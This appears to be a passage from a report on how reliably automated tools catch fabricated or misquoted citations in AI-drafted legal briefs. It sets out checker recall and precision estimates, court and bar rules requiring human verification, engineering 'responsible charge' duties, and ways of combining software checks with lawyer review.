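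The 0% in the third row is based on only about 31 test items. The 6.57% rate also counts mismatched names, and GPT-5 caught all of those too, apparently about 57. Catching all 88 items across both groups suggests a true recall above roughly 97%, which would put the remaining risk below about 8%. This is probably the fairest estimate for this kind of error.

These inputs come from different experiments. The fabrication rate covers only cases that don't exist or have the wrong name, while the recall covers all five error types. The 34% figure therefore illustrates how small error rates add up and is not a forecast for real briefs.

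Errors also cluster. If all the fabrications fell in one brief out of five, about a third of the citations in those briefs would be false. Nearly 90% of those briefs would still contain at least one fabrication after the check, but that is only about 18% of all briefs. The checker's misses may cluster as well. GPT-5 often ran out of steps on the test excerpts, all of which had fewer than 18 citations, so its recall could be much lower on a 40-citation brief checked in one run.

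The calculation also leaves out real authorities cited for the wrong point. In the Colombian benchmark, 9.7% of GPT-5.4's citations were wrong or invented. GPT-5's recall for misrepresented content was 83.2%. If a 40-citation memo had errors at the first rate and a checker found them at the second, the chance that it missed at least one would be about 48%.

### How many of the warnings are real

A checker's precision depends on how common errors are in the documents it checks. If f is the number of false warnings per correct citation, then:

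precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

False citations are far more common in LePhantomCite than in most professional work. The published scores imply roughly 37 false warnings per 100 correct citations for GPT-5 and 6 for Claude Code. The table applies those rates to a 40-citation document.

| Share of citations that are false | GPT-5: real and false warnings | GPT-5: precision | Claude Code: real and false warnings | Claude Code: precision |
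|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23%, as in the test | 7.9 and 11.4 | 41% | 5.9 and 1.8 | 76% |
| 6.57% | 2.2 and 13.9 | 14% | 1.7 and 2.2 | 42% |
| 1% | 0.3 and 14.7 | 2% | 0.3 and 2.4 | 10% |

At a 1% error rate, GPT-5's report would contain about 15 warnings per document, and in most documents all of them would be wrong. Users may well start dismissing the warnings. Claude Code's report would average fewer than three per document.

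Gaps in free databases make automated checks less reliable. Of the 27,949 distinct citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from old briefs, 2,854 had no match in CourtListener. At that rate, a brief with 40 real citations would have about four that a careless checker could report as invented.

### What lawyers have to check

None of the professional rules discussed here allows an automated check to replace a person's, but they differ on who has to check and what that person has to confirm.

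The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory and dates from 2024, comes closest to permitting reliance on software. Under the opinion, the amount of review needed depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a program on a sample of contracts may not have to reread the whole set. For court papers, however, the opinion calls for lawyers to review the output, including the citations, and correct errors before filing.

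The solicitors' code in England and Wales sets duties but does not prescribe how to meet them. Solicitors must not mislead the court, must provide a competent service, and remain accountable for work they supervise. In *Ayinde*, the court added that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. A program that fetches text from the official registry could help with that check, but the lawyer remains responsible for it.

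The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) announced a rule, in force since 15 June, under which anyone who signs a filing represents that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies whether or not the signer used AI, and the court barred lower courts from adding their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. The signer also represents that there are good grounds for the document, but only to "the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", a qualification that doesn't apply to the representation about authorities. A Florida lawyer may therefore use any checker, but the rule's wording provides no excuse if the checker fails.

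Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), a signature would certify that the signer "reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy", including that the citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. The signer would therefore be certifying the review itself as well as the accuracy of the filing. A comment excludes disputes about how to interpret real authorities, so the rule would cover an invented holding but not a weak reading of a real one. The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026. In early September the court's *Rules Advisories* still listed only the preliminary approval, and in October Demir still described the rule as a proposal.

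Other courts require a human to do the checking. From the start of 2027, the Tenth Circuit will require lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify that a human has verified all authorities and quotations. Henderson reports that if a filer violates the rule, the court may treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document or dismiss the appeal. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, a judge's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* accepts review by "the filer or another human". Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's state judges require filers to verify AI-produced citations "independently". "Independently" could arguably allow a separate tool, but a lawyer would be unwise to rely on that reading when the penalty could end the case.

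The Fifth Circuit dropped its planned AI rule after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on Reuters. The court later punished false quotations in *Fletcher* without needing a certification rule, which supports the lawyers on that point. The Tenth Circuit's clerk agreed that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept seeing filings that nobody had checked properly.

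| Source of the duty | Who has to check | What they have to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | The lawyer, to a degree that depends on the tool and task | AI output, including citations, before a court filing |
| Florida rule | Not stated; the signer answers for the result | Authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| Texas proposal | The signer | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated |
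| Tenth Circuit rule | A human | Authorities and quotations |
| Colorado judge's order | The filer or another human | AI-drafted text is accurate and citations are real |
| California State Bar guidance | A lawyer | All AI output, including analysis and citations |

California's guidance is the strictest of these about who does the work, and a court applied it in July 2026. In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a lawyer named Floyd used AI to add quotations, some of them fictitious, to an appeal brief during breaks in another trial. He asked his paralegal to verify them, but she checked an earlier draft and thought he had already verified the additions.

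The judges held that Floyd's plan would have been inappropriate even if the paralegal had done the check, according to Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026). They relied on an earlier California decision that lawyers have a fundamental duty to read the authorities they cite. If a trained person's check can't replace that reading, a program's check presumably can't either. The judges ordered Floyd to pay $1,500, partly because he took more than three months to correct the record.

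The opinion leaves some room for delegation, however. It says Floyd was obliged to personally review "the principal legal authority on which his argument relied", which may not include every citation in the brief. It also does not discourage a software check in addition to the lawyer's reading.

### What engineers have to control

Engineering ethics sets a requirement that no check of a finished document can meet. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered an engineer who used AI for a groundwater report and for design documents at the same site. The board reached different conclusions about the two jobs.

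The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles. The board had no complaint about that review, but it criticised the engineer for uploading the client's information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. The engineer gave the design documents only a cursory review, and the client then found that dimensions were misaligned and safety features required by local regulations were missing.

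The board held that using AI for the design was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer failed to keep "responsible charge" before sealing the documents. NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement in the engineering process from conception to completion, and says that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough. By this standard, an engineer who asked a chatbot for a complete specification and then ran a perfect citation checker on it would still lack responsible charge, because the engineer made none of the decisions.

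NSPE's opinion is less clear about disclosure. In the discussion, NSPE says AI's contribution warranted disclosure under its code, but it concludes that there is no obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it.

*Leading Through AI Risk*, published in August 2026 by the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a US trade association for engineering firms, draws on interviews with 21 people, including firm leaders, public clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. Every group held that engineers remain responsible for their work however much they use AI. Participants also thought AI makes independent verification more important. The institute chose people with relevant experience and warns that their agreement does not measure opinion across the profession. The agreement of insurers and licensing officials is still useful, because they help decide what happens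 to an engineer after a mistake.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argues that the more time AI saves a lawyer, the more manual checking its output needs, so the net benefit is often negligible. He calls this the "verification-value paradox". Others see value in combining automated checks with a lawyer's own review. Liu and colleagues think AI agents can already help by flagging errors in drafts before filing. Demir proposes lightweight automated checks that direct lawyers to the answers most likely to be wrong. UNC Law Library recommends both using automated checkers and reading the case.

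Yuvaraj would be right if checking the citations takes at least as long as AI saves on research and drafting. At five minutes per citation, checking 40 citations takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. At 15 minutes, which is still quick for a long judgment, it takes ten hours. No study appears to have measured both the drafting time saved and the time for a full check on the same documents, so the paradox remains an argument that has not been quantified.

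Lawyers would have to do much of that reading without AI, though. California's duty to read cited authorities also applied to lawyers who did their own research, and a careful lawyer would have read the cases before writing. AI adds to the reading when it supplies authorities the lawyer would not otherwise have cited. This may be common, since newer models put more citations in each document. Liu and colleagues also cite Chang's argument that cheaper drafting will lead to more filings. Opponents and courts would then have more to check even if each filing contained fewer errors.

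Yuvaraj also assumes that people who check manually do it well. The best evidence on this is 17 errors that Liu and colleagues confirmed in appeal briefs written before ChatGPT existed. Seven were misspelled party names, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, five were wrong volume or page numbers, and five were misquotations. One brief quoted "so theoretical and broad" where the court had written "so abstract and sweeping".

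If all 17 came from the test excerpts, human lawyers made a little over one such slip per 100 citations. The true rate is probably higher, because these are only the slips that GPT-5 flagged. All 17 concerned real cases, and most would not mislead a reader. Even so, experienced appellate lawyers missed misquotations that a text comparison would have caught.

People are less consistent when they judge whether a source supports a claim. A senior expert agreed with 95% of 40 sampled labels for misrepresented content in LePhantomCite, and Verma's analysts agreed with that study's answer key somewhat less often. Some of this disagreement reflects real ambiguity rather than mistakes, but it also means that manual checking can't eliminate errors of this type.

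In both *Del Biaggio* and *Cork v Smith*, the most serious human failures were checks that nobody did. Lawyers often tell courts that they ran out of time, and Floyd made the same excuse. Ordinary software is well suited to this problem because it applies the same comparison to every item on its list, however busy the office is.

A person who knows the field and the history of a case can notice signs of fabrication that software would not. The judges in *Del Biaggio* thought Floyd should have been suspicious of the quotations because he hadn't found them when he researched the same issue in the trial court, even though they stated exactly the point he needed and one was supposedly from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier.

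### Combining a tool with a person

A second check reduces the risk only if it covers what the first one missed. Suppose a person checks every citation after the tool and finds a fraction h of the fabrications. If their misses are independent of the tool's, the chance that a given citation is fabricated and passes both checks is p(1 − r)(1 − h). With the earlier figures and h = 0.9, the risk for a 40-citation brief falls from 34% to about 4%.

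Opening only the citations that the tool flags would leave the risk at 34%, because any fabrications the tool missed would be among the unopened citations. This approach could cut the reading by 60%, since GPT-5 would produce about 16 warnings per brief at the 6.57% rate.

Demir offers a way to decide how much human review to accept. His measure, k, is how bad a wrong citation is relative to sending a citation to a person unnecessarily. If the two are equally bad, a single cheap model does about as well as any combination. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, a combination is better for every pair of models he tested. At ten times, the best policy for most pairs sends more than half of the citations to a person.

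He knows of no measurement of k in legal work. A professional who could lose a client or a licence would surely put it at ten or more, so present tools could take over less than half of the work of judging support. The cheapest of Demir's models costs about a cent per 1,000 questions, so almost all the expense of a check is the person's time.

### Checks that software can take over

The case for delegation is strongest where software can compare the citation with a complete official source without asking a model for an opinion.

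| Check | Statutes and regulations | Court decisions | Paywalled standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Software, with a complete registry | Software, with a commercial database; a free one leaves gaps | Software, using the publisher's catalogue |
| Is it the right version, or still good law? | Software, once a person sets the date | Software finds later decisions; a person reads them | Software finds the edition; a person confirms which one the law or contract requires |
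| Is the pinpoint right? | Software | Software, if the copy has official page numbers | A person with a licensed copy |
| Do the quoted words match? | Software | Software | A person, or software with a licence to use the text |
| Does it support the claim? | A person | A person | A person |

For statutes, the professional still has to check the date and the meaning. For standards, the engineer also has to open the clause to check the wording, unless the firm has a licence that covers automated use.

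Software should do the existence and quotation checks, provided that it lists every citation it found, so that a person can spot any it missed, and that someone runs it on the final version. Floyd's paralegal had verified the earlier draft, but the false quotations entered the brief afterwards. Repeating a software check after every edit takes almost no effort, whereas nobody will reread 40 authorities each time a paragraph changes.

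The tool also needs to be tested on documents like the ones it will check. At GPT-5.1's fabrication rate, a checker would need recall of about 99.6% to keep the chance of an undetected fabrication in a 40-citation brief below 1%. To demonstrate that recall with 95% confidence, it would have to catch all of about 780 known errors, more than twice the number of non-existent and misnamed citations in LePhantomCite. A less accurate checker can be acceptable if the drafting model fabricates fewer citations. At a fabrication rate of 1.23%, recall of 98% is enough, and catching all of about 145 known errors would demonstrate it.

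Confidentiality limits which tools a firm can use. NSPE's ethics board treated uploading client data to an AI program as equivalent to publishing it, which is too sweeping for a program that runs on the firm's own computers. Simple text comparison and small models can both run there. Demir took about 90 minutes on one workstation to train a local model with eight billion parameters to imitate Jev, a cautious decision model. The copy performed almost as well as Jev, but it still picked a holding in 31% of the questions where none was right, so it would not be safe as the only check on whether a source supports a claim.

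A tool that displays the official text beside each claim would fit the rules that require human verification, because a person still reads the source before signing. It would mainly save time finding and opening documents. Comparing a displayed paragraph of a statute with the sentence that relies on it may take only a minute. A long judgment takes more time, and reading one displayed page may not satisfy a court that expects lawyers to read the authorities they cite.
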